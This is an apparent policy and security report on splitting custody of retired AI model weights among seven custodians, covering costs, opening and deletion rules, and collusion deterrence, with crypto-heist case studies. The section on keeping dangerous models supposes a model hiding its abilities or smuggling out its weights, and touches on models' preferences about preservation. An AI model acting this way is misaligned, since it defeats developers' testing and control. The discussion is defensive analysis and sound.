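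The developer should add a plain reference program that uses only basic arithmetic, with a written description of every step so that a future engineer could rebuild it in another language. The program can be very slow. A computer that reads the weights from a solid-state drive at ten gigabytes per second needs 200 seconds to read 2 TB, so it could produce about one word every three or four minutes. That is too slow for conversation but fast enough to compare the model's output with the stored test results.

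The custodians can rehearse recovery without touching the real weights. At the ceremony, the developer makes a small dummy model with the same architecture and random weights, encrypts it with a separate key, and gives each custodian a dummy share on the same kind of plate. Every five years, the custodians recover the dummy key, decrypt the dummy model, and ask an engineer from outside the developer to run it on current hardware. If any step fails, they have time to fix the instructions. The yearly proofs cover the real shares, so nobody needs to assemble the real key for practice.

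### What outsiders could verify

The root operator publishes records of its ceremonies and also has outside auditors. IANA (2026) announced a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. If the audits are annual, that run includes 2021, when nobody knew for months where Kaminsky's share was. An auditor can confirm that an organisation followed its procedures even when the procedures have a gap.

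An archive can publish stronger evidence if its custodians take their yearly challenges from a public source that nobody can predict, such as a lottery draw, and post their answers. Anyone could then check that each custodian still had its share and its encrypted file after the draw. The answers would not prove that a custodian had kept its share secret, because a copy of the share would pass the same test.

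The archived model could do the arithmetic itself while it is still in service, if it can run code and read the results. It would have less reason to trust what it read, since the developer controls its inputs and could show it a forged page. Reports from many independent people who repeated the checks would be harder to fake. But no calculation on the ciphertext can show that the model's own weights are inside, so the model has to rely on the witnesses at the ceremony for that. It can't check anything once nobody runs it, so any reassurance has to come before retirement.

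### A yearly budget

The estimate below is for one 2 TB model under a 5-of-7 rule. The amounts are assumptions, not quotations from suppliers.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | Two per custodian at $200 each, replaced every five years | $560 |
| Safes or bank boxes | $300 per custodian | $2,100 |
| Custodians' time | Three days each at $800 a day | $16,800 |
| Coordinator | One-fifth of a $150,000 post | $30,000 |
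| Outside assessor | Yearly inventory and published results | $25,000 |
| Legal advice | Export rules, court orders, contracts | $10,000 |
| Resharing meeting | $50,000 every five years | $10,000 |
| Software rehearsal | $40,000 every five years | $8,000 |
| Lost shares | One $10,000 repair every seven years | $1,400 |
| Total | | $103,860 |

Drives make up about half a percent of the total cost, so tripling their price would raise the total by about 1%. Almost all the money pays for people, so a second model with the same custodians would add little cost beyond its own key ceremony and more drives.

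The developer should probably pay in advance, in case it goes bankrupt. Thirty years would cost about $2.3 million upfront, assuming the fund earns 2% a year above inflation. A developer that finds this too expensive should cut the coordinator's hours last, because without a coordinator, a missing share may go unnoticed.

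## Opening the weights, and deciding when to delete them

Few reasons for opening an archive are urgent, and nobody can undo an opening once someone has copied the weights, so the rules should make opening slow. Deletion is also irreversible, and under a 5-of-7 rule it takes fewer custodians than opening.

### A request to open

The custody contract should list who may ask to open the weights. A reasonable list is the developer while it exists, the foundation that owns the shares and the encrypted copies, and any two custodians together. Researchers can apply through the foundation, which may reject hopeless requests but cannot approve any. An archived model can't apply, so the foundation should appoint someone to represent its interests.

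That person will need information about the model's views. Anthropic already interviews its models before retiring them, and Saad suggests in *Model weight preservation* that interviewers ask the models what they think about keeping the weights. He would first give the model a balanced summary of the arguments, because its answers can depend on what it has considered. In one case he cites, Claude planned to make some use of an option to end conversations. After someone pointed out the difference between the model and a single running instance, it objected that it had not given informed consent. Claude models also told Saad that they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. He would consider such answers, but he thinks simply deferring to them would be unsafe. An interviewer could also ask whether the model would want anyone to run it again, and for what purpose.

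| Reason for the request | What each custodian checks | What it might approve |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is insolvent | The court's own register; whether custody is still funded | Usually only resharing |
| Research | Whether a public model could answer the question; who is paying | A fixed list of experiments on an isolated machine |
| Revival for the model's benefit | The interview record; money to run the model; a plan for afterwards | A supervised service for a stated period |

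The developer's insolvency is a poor reason to open the archive, even though the archive exists to survive it. If the developer paid for custody in advance, bankruptcy doesn't make the encrypted files any less safe. The custodians should review their funding and wait to open the archive until somebody has a use for the model.

Requests to revive a model are the hardest to judge. Saad doubts that stored weights keep anyone alive, and a model may gain nothing from being revived if the money to run it lasts only a month. The custodians should at least ask what good the revival would do and who will pay for it.

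### Approvals obtained by deception

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost nearly $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in a transfer that the right people had signed. The money was in an offline wallet that required several signatures, and the signers used an interface supplied by another company, Safe{Wallet}. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* reports that hackers got into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and replaced one of the interface's files. Two days later, Bybit's signers approved what appeared to be a transfer to the correct address, but the money went to the hackers.

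In *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published the same day, Trail of Bits suspected that the hackers had infected several signers' devices. Investigators later found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's systems. The hackers needed to alter only one file because all the signers relied on the same interface.

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Fortune's *latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) puts Drift's deposits at just over $400 million. Any two members of a five-person council could approve a change to the system. According to Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the attackers posed as a trading firm, spent months befriending Drift's staff at conferences, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then got two council members to sign transactions that handed over control of the exchange.

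A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but the attackers used a feature that keeps it valid indefinitely. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) found that a change in the council's membership on 27 March cancelled the first set of signatures, and that the attackers had replaced them by 30 March. Two days later they took control and emptied the exchange in about 12 minutes, without stealing any signer's key. A mandatory delay might have given Drift time to stop them, but Safeheron's *The $300M Lost Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that Drift had removed its delay before the attack.

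A fraudster could trick an archive's custodians in much the same way as people who sign payments. The custodians' regular rehearsals use dummy shares on the same kind of plate as the real ones. A fraudster who controlled the rehearsal instructions could ask for the real plates, and five custodians would then type the real key into the fraudster's computer. The dummy plates should look obviously different and stay in a separate safe.

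Each custodian therefore has to check what it is approving through a channel that the requester doesn't control and the other custodians don't use. For example, it can look up a bankruptcy in the court's register and telephone the requester on a number from its own files. It should be wary of documents because they can be faked. Hershko and Bilgory Gretz (2026), who research threats for the custody-technology company Fireblocks, describe attackers who used AI to fake financial records while impersonating a senior member of a cryptocurrency project to a Finnish regulator. The attackers obtained the project's internet domain.

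Suppose a fraudulent request has a one-in-five chance of fooling each custodian, and each investigates independently. It has about a 26% chance of fooling at least two custodians out of five, which was Drift's rule, but only about a 0.5% chance of fooling at least five out of seven. If all seven check the request on the same website, a fraudster who alters that website needs to succeed only once, and the chance goes back up to one in five.

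An approval alone should not unlock the weights. In the Drift case, the attackers needed only the signature. An archive's custodians can instead give approval by signing a statement that names the model, the purpose, the machine, the people present and an expiry date, while their shares stay in their safes. The statement should lapse if the group of custodians changes.

The waiting period then begins. Crowell recommends 24 to 72 hours for large financial transactions, but an archive can easily wait 90 days. The foundation publishes the request, outsiders can object, and the opening goes ahead only if five custodians still approve at the end. Safeheron warns that a delay is optional if the people in charge can switch it off. An archive's delay is weaker still, because only the contract stops five custodians from meeting early or in secret. The contract should at least require all seven to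 agree before anyone shortens the wait.

Afterwards, the foundation should publish how each custodian checked the request and voted, which programs ran, what information left the room, and what the custodians destroyed. It should keep the place and exact date secret until then, because a thief who knew them could try to steal five shares as they travel to the same building.

### Assembling the key, or avoiding it

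The simplest way to open the archive is to bring five shares to a computer that never goes online. The custodians type in their shares, and the computer assembles the key and decrypts the files. Running the model at normal speed takes a large machine, because a 2 TB model needs 25 Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 GB of memory each, just to hold it. The researchers run the approved experiments in the same room, and the custodians then destroy the drives.

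In threshold decryption, the custodians can decrypt a file without assembling their shared key. This suits an archive with many models, because opening one doesn't expose the key to the rest. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the secret was 42 and the dealer published 16⁴², which is 25 modulo 389. To add a model, the developer picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 25⁵, which is 169 modulo 389. It encrypts the model under 169, stores 16⁵, which is 221 modulo 389, next to the encrypted file, and erases the 5 and the 169.

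To open the model, custodians 1, 2 and 3 raise 221 to the power of their shares, 64, 96 and 41, and get 65, 345 and 344. They then use the usual multipliers, 3, −3 and 1, as powers, which gives 65³ · 345⁻³ · 344 = 169. (Dividing by 345 is the same as multiplying by 221 here, because 345 · 221 leaves a remainder of 1.) This works because 25⁵ and 221⁴² are both 16 raised to the power 5 · 42, and the other models stay locked because nobody has calculated 42.

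Threshold decryption still puts one model's readable weights on a machine. Each custodian also has to prove that it used its real share, because a wrong number from any of them spoils the result. The published value, 25, is vulnerable to the quantum attack described earlier, which would unlock every model in the archive at once.

An attacker may be able to work out a key that nobody has assembled. Hershko and Bilgory Gretz describe a 2026 attack on THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, whose nodes jointly signed payments using a method called GG20. THORChain's version had a flaw, public for about two years by then, that leaked a little of the key at each signing. An attacker ran one of the nodes, took part in two days of routine signing, and reconstructed the whole key to a vault.

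Hershko and Bilgory Gretz blame this implementation of GG20, not threshold signing in general, and say that newer protocols include proofs that prevent the leak. Their employer sells such protocols, but their explanation is consistent with how the attack worked. An archive that opens once a decade gives an attacker far fewer chances to collect leaks. But its software may be very old by then, so the custodians should search for newly published flaws before each opening.

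### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read. In a process called attestation, they can also sign a statement that identifies the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a key service that checks this statement before releasing a model's decryption key, and encrypts the key so only the protected program can read it.

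Five custodians could do the same with their shares. Each would check the statement and encrypt its share for the protected program, so the complete key would exist only inside the processor. The custodians can read the program's source code to find out what it does, then compile it themselves and compare the result with the program in the statement.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a protected-computing company, released a draft standard for this kind of arrangement, the Weight Custody Manifest. The model's developer and a custodian both sign a policy that lists the approved programs and the hardware evidence required. A machine requesting the key must answer a one-time challenge, so it can't reuse another machine's old statement. It must also renew its permission regularly, or stop running the model and erase the key. In a revival, the custodians could use these renewals to approve one month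 of operation at a time.

The public tests provide only limited evidence. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) notes that the demonstration uses invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key, and that the 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on graphics chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. Pogorelec also describes a more basic limit. An attacker who physically extracts a processor's signing key can forge statements that look genuine, and researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on such chips.

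In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE warns that attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so attestation doesn't stop an approved program from exporting the weights. He also notes that a change of state in the Python software doesn't prove that the machine has wiped the key from its memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends, for the most dangerous models, creating the key inside the protected area and keeping it there. An archive can't safely follow this advice, because the model would be lost when the processor holding the key failed. Custodians who keep their shares on metal plates can choose the best hardware available in 2050.

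### Running a model that nobody holds

With multi-party computation, the custodians could run the model on their shares of the weights without ever decrypting them. This is slow because the computers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. In *PUMA* (2023), Ye Dong and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion weights across three computers, which took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion weights would take about 12 hours per token. PUMA also assumes that all three computers follow the instructions.

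Newer systems are faster, but *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) still describes cryptographic methods as too resource-intensive for large models shared among many participants. Pattern Labs and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer calculate with encrypted numbers. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) also notes that existing methods mostly protect users' data, not the weights. Its own method gives the most valuable part of a model to a trusted computer and most of the computation to an untrusted one. That is little help to an archive designed to avoid trusting any single party.

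Long and colleagues propose a less demanding approach. Each participant runs a few consecutive layers of the model, and neighbouring participants keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if one participant multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 4, they can change these numbers to 15 and 0.8, and the product is still 12. A thief who copied the 3 before the change and the 0.8 after it would get 2.4 instead of 12. The real system does this with large grids of numbers.

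On two small language models, with half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 rounds of changes had almost no effect on performance. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to running time and 10% to memory use. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a billion-weight model assembled from mismatched layers, which took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. Martic and colleagues needed a smaller share to restore a missing layer of an image-recognition network.

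Long and colleagues simulated all of this on one machine and assumed that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the computers. Seven custodians don't fit these assumptions well. If each ran a seventh of the layers, the model would stop whenever one of them dropped out. Giving each part to several custodians would solve that, but a smaller group could then collude to copy the whole model. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of a model that runs this way, which is a strong reason not to revive a dangerous model this way.

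| Method | Who could copy the weights | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the key on an isolated machine | Whoever controls the machine | One short study |
| Threshold decryption | Whoever controls the machine, but only for one model | An archive with many models |
| Approved hardware | Someone who breaks the processor or finds a flaw in the program | A revival lasting months |
| Multi-party computation | Enough colluding custodians | Small models, for now |
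| Unextractable Protocol Models | Participants who together run every part at the same moment | A public service with many participants |

The isolated machine is probably best for most requests, because it is easy to understand and the custodians can watch it. Approved hardware makes more sense for a long revival, when the custodians can't sit beside the machine every day.

### Why one opening can end the protection

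Someone who copies the readable weights no longer needs the key, the shares or the custodians' permission. Under the earlier assumptions, a 5-of-7 archive has about a two-in-a-billion chance of release each year. If an opening has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, it is as risky as about five million years of storage. The two-in-a-billion figure is surely too low, since it is based on custodians failing independently. But even if the true risk were a thousand times higher, one opening would be as risky as about 5,000 years of storage.

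The custodians can lower the risk by letting researchers send in experiments and take away only the results. They can also limit how fast data leaves the room. A link of 10 kilobits per second can carry about 200 words of text a second, but copying 2 TB over it would take about 50 years. Stealing a copy compressed to a quarter of that size would still take more than 12 years.

Resharing can't repair a leak of the weights or the key, because it only produces new shares of the same key. If the computer assembled the key, the custodians should encrypt the model again under a new key and split that key before they leave. Once they have tested the new copies, they should destroy every copy of the old ciphertext they can find. This protects the model from someone who stole the old key, unless they already have a copy of the old ciphertext.

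### Whether to keep a dangerous model

Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that a developer should not keep every model. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but a capable model might hide what it can do, and people have often discovered new abilities months later. He imagines Anthropic releasing a model, then finding that it is extremely good at making biological weapons. The company would have to shut it down quickly. If it kept the weights, a thief might steal them, or the model or a related one might smuggle them out. He considers this scenario plausible enough that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve its models' weights.

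He also rejects the argument that preserving models makes them less likely to resist being replaced. In his view, a company that needs a policy to avoid provoking its model into dangerous behaviour should never have released the model.

Saad finds the worry about dangerous models fairly compelling, but he doesn't conclude that developers should make no promise. An unconditional promise might make it easier to strike deals with a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers', but he doubts it would be credible. He expects a promise with safety exceptions to be more believable. Anthropic's current promise, which allows for extreme cases, is closer to his position than to Häggström's.

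Split custody should make such exceptions easier to trust. A developer that alone decides what counts as too dangerous can use the exception to delete a model that is merely embarrassing. Giving the decision to seven independent institutions prevents this.

Split custody also answers part of Häggström's objection. An encrypted model isn't running, so it can't copy itself elsewhere, and a thief needs five shares. But a related model could still help to deceive the custodians, and the cipher could fail. Suppose the chance of release over 30 years is one in a thousand. Deletion is then better if a release would do more than a thousand times as much harm as losing the model. Only the most dangerous models are likely to meet that test.

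A commenter on Häggström's essay suggested keeping the dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, studying it for a while, and perhaps deleting it on a fixed date. This compromise seems sensible, since the model may be the best evidence of how it became dangerous. The custodians could, for example, destroy it after five years unless five of them voted to extend the period. They might well extend it if public models could do the same things by then. Ordinary models should be kept unless the custodians vote to delete them, so that none is lost just because the custodians forgot to vote.

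### Who can delete, and how

Any n − k + 1 custodians can delete the model by destroying their shares, so three can do it in a 5-of-7 archive. For a fixed n, raising k makes the weights harder to open and easier to delete.

| Rule | Custodians needed to open | Custodians needed to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |

This makes deletion an easier target for a fraudster. If a fake emergency has a 20% chance of fooling each custodian, it has about a 15% chance of fooling at least three of the seven. The contract should therefore require five votes for deletion, even though three custodians can physically carry it out. Custodians who deleted their shares without those votes would be in breach, but suing them would not restore the model. A developer more worried about wrongful deletion than theft should choose 4-of-7 or pay for nine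 custodians.

Destroying three shares stops the custodians from opening the model, but a thief who had already copied one of the three could combine that copy with the four remaining shares to recover the key. All seven custodians should therefore destroy their shares, along with any spare copies and older sets. They should also destroy the ciphertext, in case someone breaks the cipher later. Direct sharing avoids this last risk because it produces no ciphertext.

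The custodians can also delete the weights in stages, which gives them time to reverse the decision. Two of them destroy their shares first, and everyone waits a month. If the deletion request turns out to be fraudulent, the other five can rebuild the missing shares with the repair method described earlier, but this is impossible once a third share is destroyed.

A month's delay is acceptable because hardly any emergency calls for deleting an archive quickly. If a thief has stolen one or two shares, the custodians can reshare. If the key has leaked but the ciphertext has not, they can add a second layer of encryption under a new key and destroy the copies that lack it. If the weights themselves have leaked, destroying the shares does not affect the stolen copy. The speed Häggström asks for matters for the copies on the developer's own servers, which the developer can shut down without the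 custodians.

The developer should be able to propose deletion and provide evidence, but it should not have a vote. It may know the most about the model, but it may also want to destroy evidence relevant to a lawsuit. No government could delete the model alone, as long as the panel keeps to the earlier limit of two custodians per government. The contract already has a separate procedure for final court orders.

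Before they vote, the custodians should hear from whoever speaks for the model and get reports from at least two outside groups that have tested it for dangerous abilities. The groups should test it while it is still in service. Otherwise the custodians might have to open the archive, and risk a leak, to find out whether the model is too dangerous to keep.

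## Collusion and refusal among custodians

In a 5-of-7 archive, only the contract stops five custodians from decrypting the model in secret, or three from blocking an opening that the other four approve. Independent institutions may do either because they judge it to be in their interest, even if no custodian has been deceived and none share a hidden owner.

### A theft with nothing missing

A theft of money shows up in an account balance. On 22 March 2026, attackers broke into the signing system of Resolv, a cryptocurrency project, and created 80 million of its dollar tokens against about $200,000 in deposits. *How Custodians Secure MPC and Multisig Wallets Against Insider Threats* (Hypernative, 2026) reports that Hypernative's monitoring software raised the alarm within minutes, before the attackers' second transaction, and that one Hypernative customer recovered all its money.

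If five custodians pool their shares, each will still pass its yearly test, because the metal plates go back into the safes and the encrypted files keep the same hashes. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that the dealer cannot detect collusion unless it can listen in on the holders.

Collusion may be discovered only if someone uses the model carelessly. If a stranger began selling access to it, the developer could send that service the prompts from the key ceremony and compare the results. The developer couldn't run this test if a buyer used the model privately. Even proof of a leak wouldn't identify the culprits, because the custodians could blame a forgotten backup at the developer.

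The safes may provide better evidence. A custodian needs its plate only for the yearly test, a resharing or a rare opening, so an unexplained entry in the safe's log would be worth investigating. Two employees should be present whenever the safe is opened. A dishonest institution could still falsify its log or copy the share during a scheduled test.

### When collusion pays

Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, estimate the temptation to rob a shared cryptocurrency wallet by dividing its value equally among the holders needed to empty it. The same calculation works for model weights. Let W be the total that buyers would pay for them, B the bond that a custodian forfeits if caught, L its other losses, such as damages and future business, and c its chance of getting caught. Collusion pays if

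W/k > c × (B + L).

Suppose a newly retired model is held under a 5-of-7 rule, so any five of its seven custodians can reconstruct the weights, and buyers would pay $50 million for them. Five colluders would get $10 million each. If each would lose a $2 million bond and another $8 million if caught, and the chance of getting caught is 10%, each faces an expected penalty of $1 million, a tenth of the gain.

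At these odds of detection, each custodian would need a $92 million bond to make collusion unprofitable, and the seven bonds would total $644 million for a $50 million model. Improving the odds of detection costs less than requiring such large bonds. A plot among five institutions might involve ten people, two at each. If each of them has a 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, and the necessary bond falls to $17 million per custodian. The developer can encourage informers by offering a reward and promising not to sue the first person who comes forward.

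Weights also lose commercial value as better models appear. Stolen weights have no public price, so this example assumes their value halves every year. Each colluder's share is then $10 million at retirement, $5 million a year later and $1.25 million after three years. After about three years and four months, the share falls below the original $1 million expected penalty.

A model's dangerous uses may lose value more slowly than its ordinary ones. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a model that can do the job without refusing or reporting them, even if better models exist. If such a buyer would always pay $20 million, each of five colluders would get $4 million whether they sold the model in its first year or its twentieth. The price should fall only once openly available models offer the same help. A developer can therefore return most of the bonds for an ordinary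 model after a few years, but not for a dangerous one.

The inequality leaves out custodians who don't act for money, such as an institute under a minister's orders or an employee who believes the model should be free. It also depends on W, which has to be guessed. Kelkar and colleagues doubt that good penalties can be set when the gain from colluding can change suddenly. When the value of a wallet is secret, they suggest letting its owner choose an amount to insure and setting the holders' deposits to match. A foundation could insure weights this way, but the payout wouldn't make a leaked model secret again.

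### Tracing a share that someone sells

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a collector who advertises $100 for each share of somebody's secret and supplies a program that disguises each share before its holder hands it over. With ordinary Shamir shares, the police can't prove that a holder sold a share even if they find the disguised version, because the dealer knows all the shares and could have made the disguised share to frame the holder.

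The solution gives each custodian something that the dealer doesn't know. For every bit of an ordinary share, the custodian receives a random string of bits, L. The dealer chooses another string, R, and splits it among all the custodians. The share's bit is 1 if L and R both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 if that number is even. For example, if L is 1011 and R is 0110, there is one such position, so the bit is 1. The dealer keeps a fingerprint of L, which is enough to recognise L but not to work it out.

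An investigator can trace a sold share by running the collector's program with different values of R. The program's behaviour reveals the first bit of L when R is 1000, and the second bit when R is 0100. Real programs make mistakes, so the actual method combines the results from many random values of R. Recovering all of L is good evidence that the custodian sold the share, because only the custodian had L.

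The investigator must first obtain both the collector's programs and the disguised shares, perhaps by posing as the collector. Goyal and colleagues think the seller can't be found without the shares. The shares in their scheme are also large. For a 32-byte key, the L strings alone take up 8,192 bytes, too much to engrave on a plate.

*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) describes a way to trace nearly ordinary Shamir shares. Suppose custodians 1 and 2 in the 3-of-5 example sell a program that contains their shares, 64 and 96. The buyer enters any third share and gets the secret. An investigator buys the program and enters made-up shares instead. Entering 0 as custodian 3's share returns 1, and entering 1 returns 2, an increase of 1. Entering 0 as custodian 4's share returns 11, and entering 1 returns 76, an increase of 65.

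These increases reveal whose shares the program contains. If the shares belong to custodians a and b, then 1 divided by the increase for custodian x is (x − a)(x − b)/ab. Modulo 97, this gives 1 for custodian 3, whose increase is 1, and 3 for custodian 4, whose increase is 65, because 65 · 3 leaves a remainder of 1. Only custodians 1 and 2 fit both results, since (3 − 1)(3 − 2)/2 = 1 and (4 − 1)(4 − 2)/2 = 3. The investigator doesn't need to understand the program or know how the sellers disguised their shares. In the real scheme, large random numbers replace the custodians' numbers 1 to 5, so each share of a 32-byte key is 64 bytes.

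A careful seller can defeat this test with a program that compares every share with the dealer's public check values and rejects invented ones, as Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *TSS-PV*. An archive that uses Feldman's or Pedersen's method publishes such values. Luong and colleagues offer a scheme that combines public checks with tracing, and timed a prototype. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) also add checks, because the earlier tracing schemes assume that the dealer handed out valid shares. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, found it easy to build programs that escape the guarantees of all previous schemes, and propose stronger ones.

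These tracing schemes apply only to groups smaller than the threshold. Five colluders in a 5-of-7 archive can decrypt the weights and sell those, which contain no trace of the shares, so they have no reason to sell a program with their shares inside. Even *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which uses quantum states as shares, has this limit. Tracing still has some value because a buyer who collects shares one at a time has to persuade somebody to sell first.

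*Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) addresses larger groups, but for systems that keep decrypting new messages. If k holders build and sell a decryption program, an investigator can test it and identify at least one of them. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) shows that, with all existing techniques, encrypted messages must get longer as k grows if the investigator is to identify nearly all the culprits. For five custodians, the extra length would hardly matter. But an archive contains a few fixed files, so the colluders can decrypt them once and never sell a program that an investigator could test.

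A proposal for AI models has the same weakness. *TCSS*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes organisations that serve a model together and jointly create its decryption key, without a dealer. If a pirate version of the service appears, an investigator queries it and produces a proof, which anyone can check, of who leaked their shares. Tracing ten culprits through a service that answers correctly 60% of the time would take about 62 queries. This could catch a pirate who still needs the shares to decrypt the model, but not one who bought the readable weights.

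### Giving colluders a reason to inform

Dziembowski and colleagues designed their scheme for groups that do reach the threshold. Anyone who recovers the secret also learns something that would prove it to a judge, which could be a blockchain program that holds the custodians' deposits. The simplest version requires all the custodians to take part:

1. Each custodian picks a secret random number. Together, these numbers determine a number X, which nobody knows.
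2. The dealer picks a short random number, Y. The dealer and the custodians jointly calculate a hash of X and Y without revealing either, and give the hash to the judge.
3. The dealer encrypts the secret with a key that depends on Y.
4. To recover the secret, the custodians send their numbers to one of them, who works out X and tries every possible Y until the hash matches.
5. If the recovery was illegal, that custodian can show X to the judge, and the others lose their deposits. The informer might receive part of the money.

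The dealer never learns X, so it can't frame an innocent custodian. A more elaborate version for thresholds such as 5-of-7 sets up separate puzzles for pairs of custodians.

The colluders could try multi-party computation so that none of them sees X. They would then have to test the possible values of Y jointly, which Dziembowski and colleagues assume is too slow. Computers that hide their inputs from each other calculate hashes much more slowly than a single computer does. The scheme uses many puzzles so that colluders can't succeed by luck. If there are 128 puzzles and the colluders can jointly calculate at most about a trillion hashes, an honest opening takes about nine trillion ordinary hashes, or two and a half hours at a billion a second.

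This assumption suits secrets that stay hidden for days, such as bids in an auction, but an archive's colluders would have decades. At 10,000 joint hashes a second, they would reach a trillion in about three years. The dealer could set harder puzzles, but those would slow honest openings too. The custodians would also need a new split after every authorised opening, because X would no longer prove anything. And an organisation that secretly controlled five shares would have nobody to inform on it. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme against colluders who use a trusted outsider, and their version no longer requires joint hashing during the setup.

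In *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, Mangipudi, Lu and Kate (2021) used a simpler threat and built a prototype. Each custodian makes a deposit, and anyone who has the secret key can take the money. If seven custodians deposit $2 million each, a colluder who sees the assembled key can take the other six deposits, worth $12 million, which is more than its $10 million share of the sale.

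A developer that created the archive's key could take the deposits too. Kelkar and colleagues describe this problem for people who back up their own keys, but leave the solution to future work. The owner could falsely report collusion, or give the key to one holder and split the reward.

The two custodians who did not collude would also lose their deposits. In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid with a plain threshold, because any five custodians could have recovered the secret. They suggest allowing only certain groups to recover it. With seven custodians, for example, the groups could be 123, 145, 167, 256, 346, 357 and 247. Any two custodians belong to exactly one group together, so two informers identify the third member. But no group is complete if custodians 1, 2 and 3 are absent, whereas blocking a plain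 3-of-7 rule takes five absences. In this example, the penalties are guaranteed to deter collusion only if every custodian acts in its own financial interest.

Colluders can write their own contract, under which each makes a side deposit before they pool their shares, and the contract destroys the deposits if anyone informs. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion. They prove that large enough side deposits defeat any reward scheme, even one with anonymous informers. Their best scheme resists side deposits of up to roughly k − 1 times the official deposit. With official deposits of $2 million and a threshold of five, the limit is only about $8 million. The protection is much better in a network with a threshold in the hundreds.

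The archive may be able to deter collusion by offering a permanent reward for informing. A colluder that gets its side deposit back can inform the next day, so colluders would have to keep their deposits locked up for as long as the reward is available, which in this case would mean decades.

| Method | Main gap for an archive | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable sharing | Five colluders can sell the weights instead of their shares | Algorithms with proofs |
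| Traceable sharing with public checks | The same | Prototype |
| Snitching | Colluders have decades for the joint calculation | Construction with proofs |
| Collusion-deterrent escrow | The developer may know the key and take the deposits | Prototype |
| TCSS, for AI model keys | A pirate may already have the readable weights | Performance estimates |

None of these methods seems to protect a real archive yet. For now, a developer would probably do better with ordinary Shamir shares, good records of who opens each safe, and a generous reward for informers.

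### Why custodians might withhold their shares

Custodians are supposed to reject bad requests, so an archive can't treat every refusal as misconduct. Refusal is a problem when a custodian blocks a request that meets the rules.

Some custodians may hold out for money. If any five of the seven shares are enough, an applicant can do without two such custodians, but once two shares are missing, all five remaining custodians are indispensable. Suppose each of the five demands $1 million for an opening and a research group would pay at most $3 million in total. The opening doesn't happen, although everyone would have gained from a lower price. The contract should therefore fix the fees from the start. A software flaw can also make one participant indispensable. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* describes a problem in a joint signing protocol that might let a single attacker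 lock everyone's funds and blackmail the others.

A custodian may also refuse because its government has told it to. Taking its bond would punish it for obeying the law, and a larger bond probably wouldn't change its decision. The other custodians can only try to reach the threshold without its share.

Even custodians who all want the secret may keep their shares to themselves. Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague explained why in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004). They assumed that each participant wants above all to learn the secret, and also prefers that few others learn it. Suppose five custodians, whose shares are all needed to recover a key, agree to announce them at the same moment. If four announce their shares and the fifth stays silent, only the fifth learns the key. If any of the other four stays silent, the fifth gains nothing by announcing. Staying silent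 is therefore never worse for a custodian and is sometimes better, so all five stay silent.

Agreeing to retry a fixed number of times doesn't give custodians a reason to reveal their shares. They all stay silent in the last round because there is no later round in which to punish them. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning works back to the first.

Halpern and Teague's remedy was to make the last round unpredictable. Dov Gordon and Jonathan Katz simplified it in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (2006). In each round, the dealer issues new shares, usually of a worthless number and occasionally of the real secret. The custodians can't tell which until they combine the shares, and if anyone stays silent, the others stop for good. Suppose a custodian values learning the secret with the others at 10 and learning it alone at 40. If one round in five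 is real, staying silent is worth 8 on average, less than the 10 from cooperating. The procedure takes five rounds on average.

An archive's custodians couldn't credibly threaten to stop cooperating for good, because punishing one member this way would mean losing the model. The isolated computer from the previous section is a better solution. Each custodian types in its share privately, so one that withholds its share learns nothing from the others' shares. This works as long as nobody has tampered with the computer.

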